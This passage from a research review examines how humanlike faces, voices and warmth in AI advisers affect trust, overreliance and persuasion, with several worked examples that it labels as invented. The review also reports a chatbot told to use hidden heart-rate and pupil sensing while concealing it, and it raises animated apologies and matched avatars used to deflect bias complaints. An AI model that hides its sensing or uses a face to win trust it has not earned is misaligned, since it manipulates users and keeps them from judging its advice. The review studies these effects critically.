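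The avatar asked four questions in about three minutes, with a language model writing its replies. Participants then rated how much they trusted it. The same avatar then rejected them in a recorded video, with the same wording for everyone. Afterward, participants rated how fair the outcome was and whether their ethnicity or gender had affected how the interviewer treated them. The researchers had fixed the decision in advance, so no avatar was fairer than another.

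| Rating | Groups compared | Averages | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the interviewer's competence and reliability (1 to 7) | Black or white avatar | 5.64 and 5.28 | .020 |
| Willingness to have another AI interview (1 to 5) | Black or white avatar | 4.07 and 3.70 | .019 |
| Comfort with AI assessment (1 to 5) | Black or white avatar | 3.83 and 3.37 | .040 |
| Belief that ethnicity affected treatment (1 to 5) | Avatar of another race or the same race | 2.19 and 1.82 | .027 |
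| Fairness of the outcome (1 to 5) | Match on one trait, or on both or neither | 2.63 and 2.91 | .030 |

Each of these differences is about 0.3 standard deviations (partial eta squared of .020 to .026). That is similar to the average effect of adding a face in the 2007 meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues, although here every participant saw a face.

Participants did not trust an avatar of their own race more than one of another race. Average trust was between 5.44 and 5.53 in all four matching groups, even though Dennis says that people want to deal with figures of their own race. Webcam eye tracking showed that participants looked more intently at the face of an avatar of another race during the interview, but their ratings differed only after the rejection, when those who had met an avatar of another race were more inclined to suspect ethnic bias. Suspicion was low in both groups, averaging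 around 2 on a scale where 1 meant strong disagreement.

People who matched the avatar on one trait rated the outcome as less fair than people who matched on both or neither, and those last two groups gave almost the same rating. A preference for one's own group does not explain this pattern on its own, because it should have led people who matched on both traits to give the highest ratings and people who matched on neither to give the lowest. Lau and colleagues suggest that mixed cues invite more scrutiny, but they did not test this explanation.

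No single result in the table is strong enough to rely on. The paper reports about three dozen statistical tests. Seven had p-values below the usual .05 threshold, all between .019 and .040, and chance alone would produce about two such results. The tests are also not independent. People who felt comfortable with the interview would also tend to trust the interviewer, so one chance difference between groups could show up in several tests. The avatar's appearance probably affected some judgments, but a repeat of the study might not find effects on the same ones.

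The earlier *Hi. I'm Molly, Your Virtual Interviewer!* (Biswas, Jung and colleagues, 2024) varied the gender and skin color of a virtual interviewer among 218 participants and found that neither significantly affected people's overall experience. The interviewer asked recorded questions and did not reject anyone. Bad news may prompt people to look for bias, which would explain why only the newer study found it. But this can't explain the higher trust in Black avatars, because Lau's participants rated trust before they heard the decision.

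The study broadens the critics' argument, because a face can also cost a system trust that it deserves. It also points to a form of misuse in which an employer whose software actually discriminates might reduce complaints by showing each applicant an interviewer of their own race, without correcting the software.

### Humanlike voices and perceived security risk

Critics also say that people can't tell from a face how a company handles data. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) describes a related survey, about voices rather than faces, in which Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and his colleagues questioned 277 users of assistants such as Siri and Alexa. People who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and people who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Humanlikeness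 was linked to perceived risk only through enjoyment. Chen reports that the effect grew stronger as people felt more comfortable.

Critics would expect this pattern, since a pleasant voice doesn't change what an assistant records or who can obtain it. However, the researchers did not assign people to different voices. People who already like their assistant may describe it as more humanlike, and people who have used one for years without trouble may enjoy it more and worry less. The survey also measured only how risky people thought the assistants were, so it can't show that anyone underestimated the danger.

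Even as a parallel, it complicates the case against faces, because a friendly voice may already ease people's worries about security without one.

### What a face can usefully convey

The third step of the critics' argument is most convincing for a face's fixed appearance, such as its age, race or resemblance to a film star. It is less convincing for the face's movements and expressions, because these can give users useful information. A glance away can show that the system is still working on an answer, and parted lips can show that it is about to speak. A doubtful look could warn users to check a particular answer. Díaz and colleagues accept that seeing human qualities in a machine can sometimes help people calibrate their trust, or match it to how well the machine performs.

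This works only if the expression depends on how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose a medical avatar frowns slightly whenever the model behind it has low confidence, and its answers are right 95% of the time without the frown and 60% of the time with it. Patients can then use the frown to judge how much to trust an answer. But Deskmate's expressions depend only on the sound of the voice, so a doubtful look from it would be no guide to whether the answer was sound. Users can't tell these two designs apart by watching the face.

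The research on low literacy that Chattopadhyay describes suggests that faces may also make a service easier to use for people who read poorly. A voice alone might provide much of this benefit, though a visible figure can also point to the line it is explaining. Some of the ethical works in Ferrario's review argue that humanlike chatbots could make people more open to care and support them when no clinician is available. The review found that authors had discussed such benefits in much less depth than the risks.

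Another reply is that people sometimes trust software too little. They may abandon a program after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a person would. This is known as algorithm aversion, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that a celebrity's likeness can counteract it. If so, people could be judging the ordinary agent too harshly, and their forgiveness of the digital twin could be the more accurate response.

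The same research group has tried this for public health. The University of Warwick describes an experiment in which either a digital Hugh Jackman or an unknown digital human delivered a message about skin cancer. The celebrity's likeness and the chance to interact each increased trust. More trust in an accurate message could save lives, but the same avatar could presumably make a false message more credible too. The reply can therefore justify putting a persuasive face on a system that somebody has checked, but it gives users no reason to trust a system because of its face.

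### Making the system worse behind the same face

The views differ most clearly on what happens when the system's quality changes. An experimenter could give some participants an adviser with a face and others the same advice from a voice alone, make the advice less accurate without announcing it, and see whether trust falls in each group. Trust ratings have no correct value, so it would help to ask participants how many of the next 100 answers they expect to be right and compare their estimates with the number that are right.

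The table gives invented results for an adviser that starts out right 90% of the time and drops to 60%.

| | Before the decline | After the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Answers actually right | 90 | 60 |
| Expected with voice alone | 75 | 65 |
| Expected with a face that always adds the same trust | 85 | 75 |
| Expected with a face that cushions failure | 85 | 83 |
| Expected with a face that signals doubt | 85 | 60 |

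Before the decline, all three faces are equally good at correcting trust that is too low, so a company that tested only a working product would see no difference between them.

After the decline, people who see the face that signals doubt have an accurate estimate, while those who see the face that cushions failure are 23 points too confident. With the face that always adds the same amount, trust falls exactly as far as it does with the voice alone, but people end up 15 points too confident instead of 5. A face can therefore win unearned trust even when trust falls after the decline. To rule this out, people's expectations must be at least as close to the truth as they would have been without the face.

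The celebrity experiments come closest to this test because they examined reactions to mistakes as well as to good service. Their results seem to fit best with the idea that a face softens people's reactions to failure. But a single visible mistake is little evidence of how often a system fails, so it can't show how much trust the agent should have lost. Experimenters would need to show people enough right and wrong answers for them to notice a change in how often the system fails, and count how often they accept the wrong ones.

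## Does reliance follow accuracy when the adviser has a face?

People can reject advice from an adviser they trust or follow advice from one they distrust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also rely on AI to save time or effort. A tired user may accept an answer from a system they would rate poorly because checking it would take ten minutes.

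People sometimes conform more to an adviser they rate as less trustworthy. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment by Lee and Nass in which students saw the opinions of fictional participants in a text box, beside a stick figure or beside an animated figure with facial expressions. The students rated the animated figure the most trustworthy and competent, but they conformed most to the text box. In *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement with misleading details, supposedly prepared by a robot. The details misled people equally whether the robot looked human, mechanical or an uncanny blend of the two.

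An adviser's looks can affect how accurate people think it is. Yuksel, Collisson and Czerwinski (2017), in *Brains or Beauty*, varied how reliable and how attractive an agent was. Attractiveness may have affected people's ratings of trust and accuracy even more than reliability did. Recording how often people accept right and wrong advice is therefore a better test of whether reliance follows accuracy than asking them how accurate the adviser is.

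### Two rates and a worked example

An experiment needs to measure both the overreliance rate, which is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and the underreliance rate, which is the share of right advice that they reject. Someone who accepts all advice has an overreliance rate of 100% and an underreliance rate of zero.

Suppose an adviser gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right. Some users read the advice as text, and others hear it from a talking face. These numbers are invented:

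| | Text | Face |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 75 | 79 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Underreliance rate | 6% | 1% |
| Overreliance rate | 40% | 70% |
| Good decisions (of 100) | 87 | 85 |

A good decision here means accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. Users advised by a face accept more advice in total than those advised by text (93 pieces compared with 83) but make slightly fewer good decisions.

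With the face, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice falls from 54 percentage points to 29. This drop doesn't establish that the face made people worse at telling right advice from wrong, because the gap has to shrink when people accept nearly everything. Signal detection theory separates people's judgment from their general willingness to say yes.

The theory assumes that each piece of advice strikes the user as more or less convincing. Right advice is more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the user accepts anything above some threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average right advice and the average wrong advice, in standard deviations:

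d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The example gives

text: z(0.9375) − z(0.40) ≈ 1.53 + 0.25 ≈ 1.8

face: z(0.9875) − z(0.70) ≈ 2.24 − 0.52 ≈ 1.7

People advised by an AI with a face are almost as good at telling right advice from wrong as people advised by text, but their threshold for accepting advice is about 0.7 standard deviations lower. A general warning might raise that threshold, but people would then also reject more right advice.

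The lower threshold could help users if the adviser is very accurate and hurt them if it is mediocre. Users who see a face accept an extra 5% of right advice and an extra 30% of wrong advice. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one, the face helps only when the adviser is right more than about 86% of the time (0.30 ÷ 0.35). If it does ten times as much harm, the adviser has to be right more than 98% of the time.

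d′ is unstable when people accept almost everything. If face users had accepted 78 pieces of correct advice instead of 79, their d′ would have been about 1.4. A real experiment would need many more decisions to show that judgment had stayed the same.

### Interfaces and wording that change reliance without a face

Experiments on advisers without faces have found much the same pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. They therefore rejected 28% of the right advice (underreliance) and followed 61% of the wrong advice (overreliance), which gives a d′ of only about 0.3. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the advice but did not help them tell right advice from wrong.

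Conversation can have a similar effect. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested different ways of explaining an AI system's advice, including a dashboard of explanations and an agent built on a language model. People relied on the advice more when they had a dashboard or could ask questions in conversation. People who started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it for wrong advice when they used the language-model agent than when they had the dashboard or no explanations. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so checking accuracy alone would have missed this problem.

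Warmth is closer to what a friendly face adds. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six difficult multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. The chatbot gave about half of the participants plain answers and gave the rest the same answers in a warm style, with emojis, emotional words and an opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could also search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

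People agreed with the warm chatbot more than the neutral one when it was wrong (a difference of 0.72 in log-odds, p = .030). Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing, so a person with a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 58% chance of accepting it from the warm one.

Warmth seems to have made people more willing to agree with whatever the chatbot said, much like the face in the invented example. Yazan and colleagues emphasize that warmth had a significant effect only on wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large (0.66, p = .057), and the difference is too small to suggest that warmth works mainly on errors. Warmth had no detectable effect on overall accuracy, as one would expect if the gains on right answers offset the losses on wrong ones.

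Warmth did not detectably change whether people checked the answers, either. Checking depended mostly on the person, with 82 participants visiting ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never visiting any. People who visited more of these pages were not more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people had already anchored on the chatbot's answer and took a single matching source as enough. If a face works like warmth, a link to sources beneath the avatar may not protect users much.

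The estimates of warmth's effect may be biased because the analysis adjusted for two ratings that participants gave after seeing the chatbot's answers. They rated how much they trusted chatbots and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. If warmth influenced those ratings, adjusting for them removed part of its effect or distorted it. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one), so the experiment compared two degrees of warmth.

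None of these studies shows how closely reliance follows changes in accuracy. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, using an AI tool that draws diagrams. Each of 577 people watched the tool attempt ten tasks and fail at one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use it themselves and earn $0.50 for each success.

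| Failures seen (of 10) | Average bid | Bid that breaks even if the success rate continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column shows the tool's apparent value, which is the success rate multiplied by the reward. As errors increased, this value fell by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6. People also bid furthest below the apparent value when the tool worked best. They may have disliked the risk or doubted their own ability to write instructions for the tool, and either would lower every bid.

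The results are a useful baseline for testing the effect of a face. A face that always added the same amount of trust would raise all three bids equally, while one that reduced the trust lost after failure would bring the bids closer together.

### Faces that give wrong advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports that people accepted wrong advice from a talking face in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said which mark it had carried, heard a humanlike robot's opinion, and answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot, which had been introduced as fallible, spoke with facial expressions and gestures and disagreed with participants at random in half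 of the trials.

When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than guessing. These figures imply that, in disagreements, participants gave up a right answer about 53% of the time and corrected a wrong one about 72% of the time. They had only a weak sense of when to listen (d′ ≈ 0.5).

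Changing an answer could be reasonable. Participants were only 55% confident in their first answers on average, and they never found out whether they or the robot had been right. Someone who is unsure and believes the robot is usually correct should defer to it. The mistake was believing that the robot was competent, and people who rated it as more intelligent deferred to it more often.

The experiment provides less evidence about what a face adds. Some participants met a life-size robot and others saw an animated version projected on a screen, but both versions had a face. The two had about the same influence, so a figure on a screen can sway people as much as a physical machine. In a second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues varied how humanlike the projected robot was and found modestly more trust in the most humanlike version than in the least. People usually followed every version when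 they disagreed with it, so most of the overreliance did not depend on a highly humanlike design.

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, compared an automated adviser that had a face with one that didn't. Students looked through a simulated submarine periscope and identified the type and heading of 96 ships. The adviser, called SAM, was right about half of them. Some students saw a picture of a humanoid robot as SAM spoke, and others saw a camera lens. They could accept SAM's advice or enter their own answer, and after each ship they learned whether they had been right.

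The 93 students in the analysis separated right advice from wrong about equally well whether the picture showed the robot's face or the lens. Average d′, a measure of this ability, was 3.06 with the face and 2.87 with the lens. This difference was not detectable statistically, and the data were about 3.7 times as likely if appearance had no effect as if it had one. Average trust ratings were identical (4.93). These students judged advice much better than Holbrook's participants did, probably because they got feedback and had been told that SAM struggled in haze and fog.

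SAM's tone of voice mattered far more. For one group, SAM's pitch rose, as in a question, on the part of the answer that was wrong and fell on the parts that were right. Average d′ was 4.54 in this group, compared with 2.06 for a monotone voice and 2.16 for a voice that rose and fell at random. The random voice seemed more human than the monotone one but was no more useful. These results support the idea that an avatar's expressions can help people if they carry information about accuracy. But they show an upper limit on the benefit, because SAM's tone always matched the answer's accuracy and the experimenters had trained students to interpret it, whereas a real system often can't detect its own errors.

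The result for the picture is weaker evidence that faces are harmless. The image did not move, and students who saw it did not rate SAM as more humanlike than students who saw the lens. *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, by Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley, reports the same difficulty. Carter and colleagues also analyzed d′ but not the overall rate of acceptance, so they could have missed an effect like the one in the invented example, where d′ hardly changes but the overreliance rate rises from 40% to 70%.

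Earlier experiments on reliance mostly found no effect of humanlike features. Carter and colleagues describe null results for a simulated bomb disposal robot, a drone that searched for potholes and an industrial robot. But they also describe a medical app that young adults, though not older adults, relied on more when it showed a photograph of a young female doctor. Jensen and colleagues found in 2020 that a humanlike way of communicating could make an agent seem more human without necessarily changing how much people trusted or relied on it.

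Very few studies have people take advice from a modern talking face that is sometimes wrong and record what they accept, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to do so. *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* tested a hospital avatar that used a recent language model, but the 165 participants only watched videos of it answering questions from hospital brochures and then rated their trust. Reviews of uncanny valley research have also found few live behavioral tests. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, reports mixed results from experiments on humanlike features in general, with several finding no effect on trust or an effect only under certain conditions.

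There is good evidence that people accept a lot of wrong advice from a confident talking machine, and fairly good evidence that adding a static humanlike picture makes little difference. It is unknown whether people overrely on a current avatar more often than on the same voice alone. The warmth study makes this plausible, since an avatar can smile and nod as well as use friendly words.

### Trust after repeated errors

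A face might also affect how people react when they notice an adviser's mistakes. *Almost Human* (de Visser and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human agent gave advice that gradually became less reliable. Errors reduced trust less when the agent was more humanlike, in both people's ratings and their behavior. De Visser and colleagues call this trust resilience.

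*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), a replication, found little evidence that trust in any agent was resilient as its advice became less reliable, though trust declined differently for different agents. Sixty people worked out the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they guessed alone, received a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, rated their trust and gave a final answer. The reliability of the recommendations fell in stages from 100% to zero. Every participant dealt with all four agents, so people who had seen one become unreliable may have grown suspicious of the rest, which could have hidden a difference between agents.

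Newer research by Topoglu and colleagues in *Science Robotics*, however, suggests that a physical robot's expressiveness may backfire when it makes a mistake, according to Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes*. People may react to the error more as a social violation than as a technical failure. An expressive avatar might provoke the same reaction, though a figure on a phone may seem less like a partner who has let them down.

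If a face does make trust more resilient, that is useful after an isolated error. Suppose an adviser has been right 18 times out of 20. One more error lowers its accuracy from 90% to about 86%, which is little reason to stop using it. A face that countered algorithm aversion in such cases would reduce underreliance.

Ten errors in a row would lower the same record to 60%, and reliance should fall a long way. But a forgiving user can see each new error as another isolated slip. De Visser's experiments are closer to this case because the advice was getting worse. People who kept more of their trust in the humanlike agents did so as the agents became less accurate. Their trust may still have matched the agents' accuracy better than that of people who stopped using the computer too early. Showing that they relied too much would require comparing, at each stage, how often people accepted the advice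 with how often it was right.

Designers could also encourage users to forgive errors without fixing the cause. Holbrook and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot made an obvious error and reacted with humanlike emotion in its face and voice. People found it more trustworthy than a neutral version that had made no error. An apologetic look may be reasonable evidence that a system has detected its mistake and so can correct it. But a company can animate the apology without building the detection, and users who accept it will keep following advice that is no better than before. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* raises a related concern in its title. If people blame a low-ranking, humanlike assistant less, they may also be slower to report its failures.

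People can forgive an error only if they notice it, and they often don't. Holbrook's participants got no feedback, so they went on following random advice. Someone who asks an avatar about a pension or a persistent cough may not learn for years whether the answer was right. In such cases, whether people accept the advice in the first place matters more than how quickly they lose trust afterward, and a face that makes them more willing to accept it could do harm before anyone notices an error.

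## Does a face persuade more than text or voice?

The advice in experiments on reliance can be right or wrong, but persuasion often concerns opinions and purchases, where there may be no right answer. Researchers therefore measure how far people's views or choices move in the direction the speaker is pushing.

Language models already persuade people in plain text. In experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with a model that was trying to persuade them. Conversations with GPT-4o changed their views 41% more than a fixed AI-written message did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that models can be more persuasive than expert human persuaders in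 writing.

Adding a face may make an AI only slightly more persuasive, judging by research on recorded political messages, including *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. But unlike a recording, a live avatar can respond to the listener.

### The MIT avatar experiment

*Whale You Go Green* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study from the MIT Media Lab, tested whether avatars could get people to choose products with less packaging. The researchers randomly assigned 576 US adults to six groups of 94 to 100 people. Four groups each talked aloud with a different avatar: a beluga whale, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group used a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Each conversation lasted at least five minutes. The researchers told participants that the Thunberg and Watson avatars were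 simulations and that neither woman had endorsed them.

All five agents had the same facts about packaging and recycling, but they used different appeals. The whale described how its home was changing, Thunberg's avatar appealed to moral consistency, and Watson's offered warm encouragement. The unnamed woman and the chatbot had closely matched instructions to act as ordinary conversation partners, so comparing those two comes closest to testing the effect of the interface itself.

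Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two equally priced products in each of four categories: snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit. One product in each pair had less packaging, so scores ran from 0 to 4. The table shows the results in numbers of choices. The differences are adjusted for starting scores and personal characteristics.

| Group | Average rise in score | Difference from no conversation | Difference from text chatbot | Difference from no conversation, two months later |
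|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Greta Thunberg | 1.07 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Emma Watson | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Text chatbot | 0.62 | 0.00 | – | −0.05 |
| No conversation | 0.57 | – | – | – |

All four avatars led to more sustainable choices than the chatbot, by 10 to 15 per 100 (β = .398 to .604), and these differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The avatars did not differ significantly from one another (p = .50), so a famous face had no clear advantage here, although celebrity likenesses raised trust in the customer service experiments by Yuan and colleagues. Even people who had no conversation improved by 0.57 choices, probably because doing the task twice made its purpose easier to guess, and people who talked to the chatbot improved barely more than that.

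Only the whale avatar significantly raised environmental attitude scores compared with no conversation, by 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 7. No avatar significantly changed how much of a bonus people would pledge to a climate cause, their willingness to share climate information or their support for climate policies. Persuasion can affect attitudes and actions differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 versions of an AI conversation and found that their effects on attitudes and on behavior were uncorrelated. In a second study, conversations focused on information about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to act.

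Participants' ratings suggest that the avatars did not influence choices by seeming more trustworthy. Participants rated the unnamed woman and the chatbot equally credible overall (4.69 out of 7) and almost equally trustworthy (4.62 and 4.57), yet the woman influenced their choices more. A study that measured only trust would have missed this difference.

### The whale two months later

About two months after the first session, 287 participants returned and repeated the product task before a "booster" conversation. Only the whale group differed significantly from the group that had no conversation, choosing 0.66 more sustainable products (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.10). This doesn't establish that the whale worked better than the other avatars. The estimate for the Thunberg avatar was also fairly large, and its interval only just included zero (−0.02 to 0.92). Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn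 also compared the whale directly with the average of the other three avatars and found a difference of 0.33, which was not quite significant (p = .056).

The later result also doesn't measure how long the effect of a single conversation lasts, because participants could talk to the same agent again in August 2026, between the two main sessions. A software fault lost many of the records from that extra session, so the researchers could not analyze it properly. Among people who came back, the whale group's average score rose from 2.86 straight after the first conversation to 3.24 at the follow-up. The score would have fallen if the effect had only been fading, so the extra conversation may have contributed to the rise. The booster had no detectable effect, partly because half of the whale group already had the maximum score.

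Half of the sample did not return. Those who returned were older, more agreeable and more conscientious, so the later findings may not apply to those who left. But a similar share returned in every group (46% to 55%), which makes it less likely that dropout created the whale's advantage.

The whale's story may have mattered more than its appearance. It spoke as an animal being harmed by pollution and warming, and 22 of the 97 people who met it mentioned affected animals or ecosystems in their feedback, compared with one person across all the other groups. No group used a text chatbot that told the same story, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the story from that of the whale's appearance.

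### Why the avatars may have outperformed the chatbot

Participants in the experiment made choices on a screen without spending any money, soon after talking about packaging, and some may have picked the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A talking figure could strengthen that tendency, much as Krämer's humanlike television guide nudged people toward the documentary. The MIT avatars may likewise have encouraged people to look responsible without changing what they would buy. A better test would use real products, or a small payment that participants gave up by choosing less packaging.

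The avatars also spoke in a synthetic voice and let people speak their replies, while chatbot users read and typed. The comparison had no voice-only group, so the voice could account for the whole difference. Replying aloud may also matter, since a person who says they could buy refills might feel more bound to choose them a minute later.

A voice can persuade without a face. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued against people's opinions in text and in audio. In both formats, their opinions moved further toward the model's position than those of people who had discussed an unrelated subject. However, only 24 people used audio, they also saw a transcript, and the paper reports no direct test of audio against text, so the results don't show whether a voice adds to the effect of the words.

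The MIT faces may not have moved. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn describe the visual material in their system as static. If participants saw still pictures while they listened, the results may not carry over to an avatar that nods, smiles and moves its lips.

The chatbot and the spoken characters also differed in what they said. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the chatbot's replies, while the spoken conversations ran on a platform from the voice company ElevenLabs, and the paper does not name the language model behind them. An automatic classifier looked for persuasive techniques in short stretches of each conversation. It found questions or prompts for reflection in 84% of stretches with the chatbot, 72% with the unnamed woman and 53% with the whale. Nobody checked the classifier against human judgments, so these figures are rough. But the chatbot may have had no effect partly because it kept asking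 people what they thought instead of making a case, while other text systems that have had large effects were instructed to persuade.

### Digital future selves and healthy snacks

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite two earlier studies as signs that a visible figure doesn't always help. In one, *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 92 American adults talked with an AI for about seven to ten minutes. For three of the four groups, the AI played the participant's future self, 30 years older. The system aged a photograph of the participant, and Claude 4 invented memories for the future self based on the participant's account of their life and hopes. One group typed to this future self, another heard it in a clone of their own voice, and a third heard the cloned voice from an animated version of the aged photograph. The control group talked to a neutral voice.

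The text, voice and avatar versions were all meant to strengthen future self-continuity, the feeling of being connected to the person one will become. All three did this better than the control, by 0.60 points for text, 0.76 for voice and 0.74 for the avatar, and they did not differ significantly from one another. The avatar produced the largest gain in how vividly people imagined their future selves (1.08, compared with 0.88 for voice and 0.86 for text), but this advantage was not significant. Ratings of trust (p = .711) and persuasiveness (p = .199) did not differ significantly across the four groups, including the control.

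With 23 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two formats only if it was about 0.85 standard deviations or larger. The average effect of adding a face in the 2007 meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues was about 0.32, which would take roughly 150 people per group to detect. The result therefore rules out a very large advantage for the avatar, but a smaller one that would still be useful remains possible.

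The study also tests the effect of animating a face rather than of having one, because people in the text and voice groups saw the aged photograph as a still picture. The avatar's average realism rating was 5.41, slightly below voice (5.55) and text (5.71), perhaps because people notice flaws more easily when their own face starts to move.

The snack study is weaker evidence than its place in the MIT paper suggests. In *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality* (Lim, Schmälzle and Bente, 2024), 60 people discussed nutrition with a health coach built on GPT-4. Forty wore a headset and sat opposite the coach in a virtual living room, and 20 typed to it. Afterward, the researchers offered everyone a snack, apparently as thanks, and noted whether they took nuts or fruit snacks rather than cookies or sugary crackers.

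People in virtual reality felt more social presence than those who typed (3.16 compared with 2.81 on a five-point scale, p = .032). Lim and colleagues did not compare snack choices between these two groups, only within the virtual reality groups, to test whether having a coach of the same gender helped. If anything, people leaned toward healthier snacks after meeting a coach of the other gender, but no comparison between individual pairings was significant.

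The MIT paper cites this study for the finding that a body increased presence but did not reliably lead to healthier snacks. However, nobody compared the snacks people chose with and without a body, so the study is not evidence for or against an effect on snack choice. The hidden measure is still worth copying because people who think the experiment is over have less reason to choose a snack to please the researcher, and they eat what they choose.

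### Isolating the face

An experiment on persuasion could isolate the effect of a face by using Deskmate, an avatar tool that Hamada and Gu described in November 2026. Deskmate takes its sound from a browser tab, so adding the avatar doesn't change how the voice AI runs. The developers have tried this with ChatGPT and Grok. Experimenters can randomly assign people to see no avatar, a still avatar or one whose mouth moves with the voice.

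Deskmate's version for online experiments hides the avatar while participants answer questionnaires. This would help with the worry about the MIT product choices, because everyone would answer on the same screen, without a figure that seemed to be watching. Hamada and Gu have not yet run a study with participants, so the result of such an experiment is unknown. A null result might also reflect a limit of Deskmate, which moves the avatar's mouth without recognizing speech sounds.

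This design measures the face's total effect, including any effect it has by changing the conversation. Topics differed between formats in Future You, where career and business made up 52.6% of the text group's messages, while the voice and avatar groups talked more about the meaning of life and their hopes for the future.

The difference between total and direct effects can be written precisely. Let Y(face, conversation) be the score a person would get with a particular face and a particular conversation. Let C₁ be the conversation they would have with the face and C₀ the one they would have without it. Then

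total effect = average of Y(face, C₁) − Y(no face, C₀)

direct effect = average of Y(face, c) − Y(no face, c)

where c is the same in both cases, such as a recorded speech. The direct effect may depend on the recording, because a smile might help a joke more than a statistic, so it would be best to use several.

Comparing only live conversations that were alike would not measure the avatar's effect on choices. Suppose half of the participants care about packaging and would choose three sustainable products, while the other half would choose one. Without an avatar, only those who care have long conversations, but when there is an avatar, everyone does. The avatar doesn't change anyone's choices, so the average is two sustainable products with or without it. But if the researcher looks only at long conversations, the average is three without the avatar and two with it. The avatar seems to discourage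 sustainable choices only because it kept the less interested participants talking, so they are included in the average.

Anyone setting legal limits on manipulation needs to know the total effect of a face, including any effect it has by changing the conversation, because users will experience all of it. The direct effect, with the conversation held constant, is more useful for explaining why a face persuades. If most of the total effect comes through the conversation, a designer could produce much of it without a face by changing the words.

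Either experiment would have to be large. The MIT results imply that the unnamed woman's advantage over the chatbot was about 0.4 standard deviations. If half of that came from the voice and half from the face, reliably detecting the face's share would take about 400 people in each group, four times the size of MIT's groups.

### Systems that also sense the user

Some agents, including Tavus's, respond to the user's facial expressions and tone of voice as well as their words. An agent that can detect doubt or boredom might change its argument at the right moment.

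*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a persuasive chatbot with hidden sensing on 24 people. Each wore a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size, and had four spoken conversations with the chatbot, which was based on GPT-4 Turbo and argued against opinions the participant held. In two conversations, the chatbot received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither. The experimenter revealed the sensing halfway through, so each person had one conversation of each kind before knowing about it and one of each kind afterward.

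Before people knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive with it than without it, on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, people shifted 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position with sensing than without it (0.06 to 1.07). They moved toward that position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it, and sensing roughly tripled the estimated odds of such a move (odds ratio 3.20). In the conversations after the experimenter revealed the sensing, the difference in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points. These conversations always came last, so tiredness or familiarity could have contributed to the drop.

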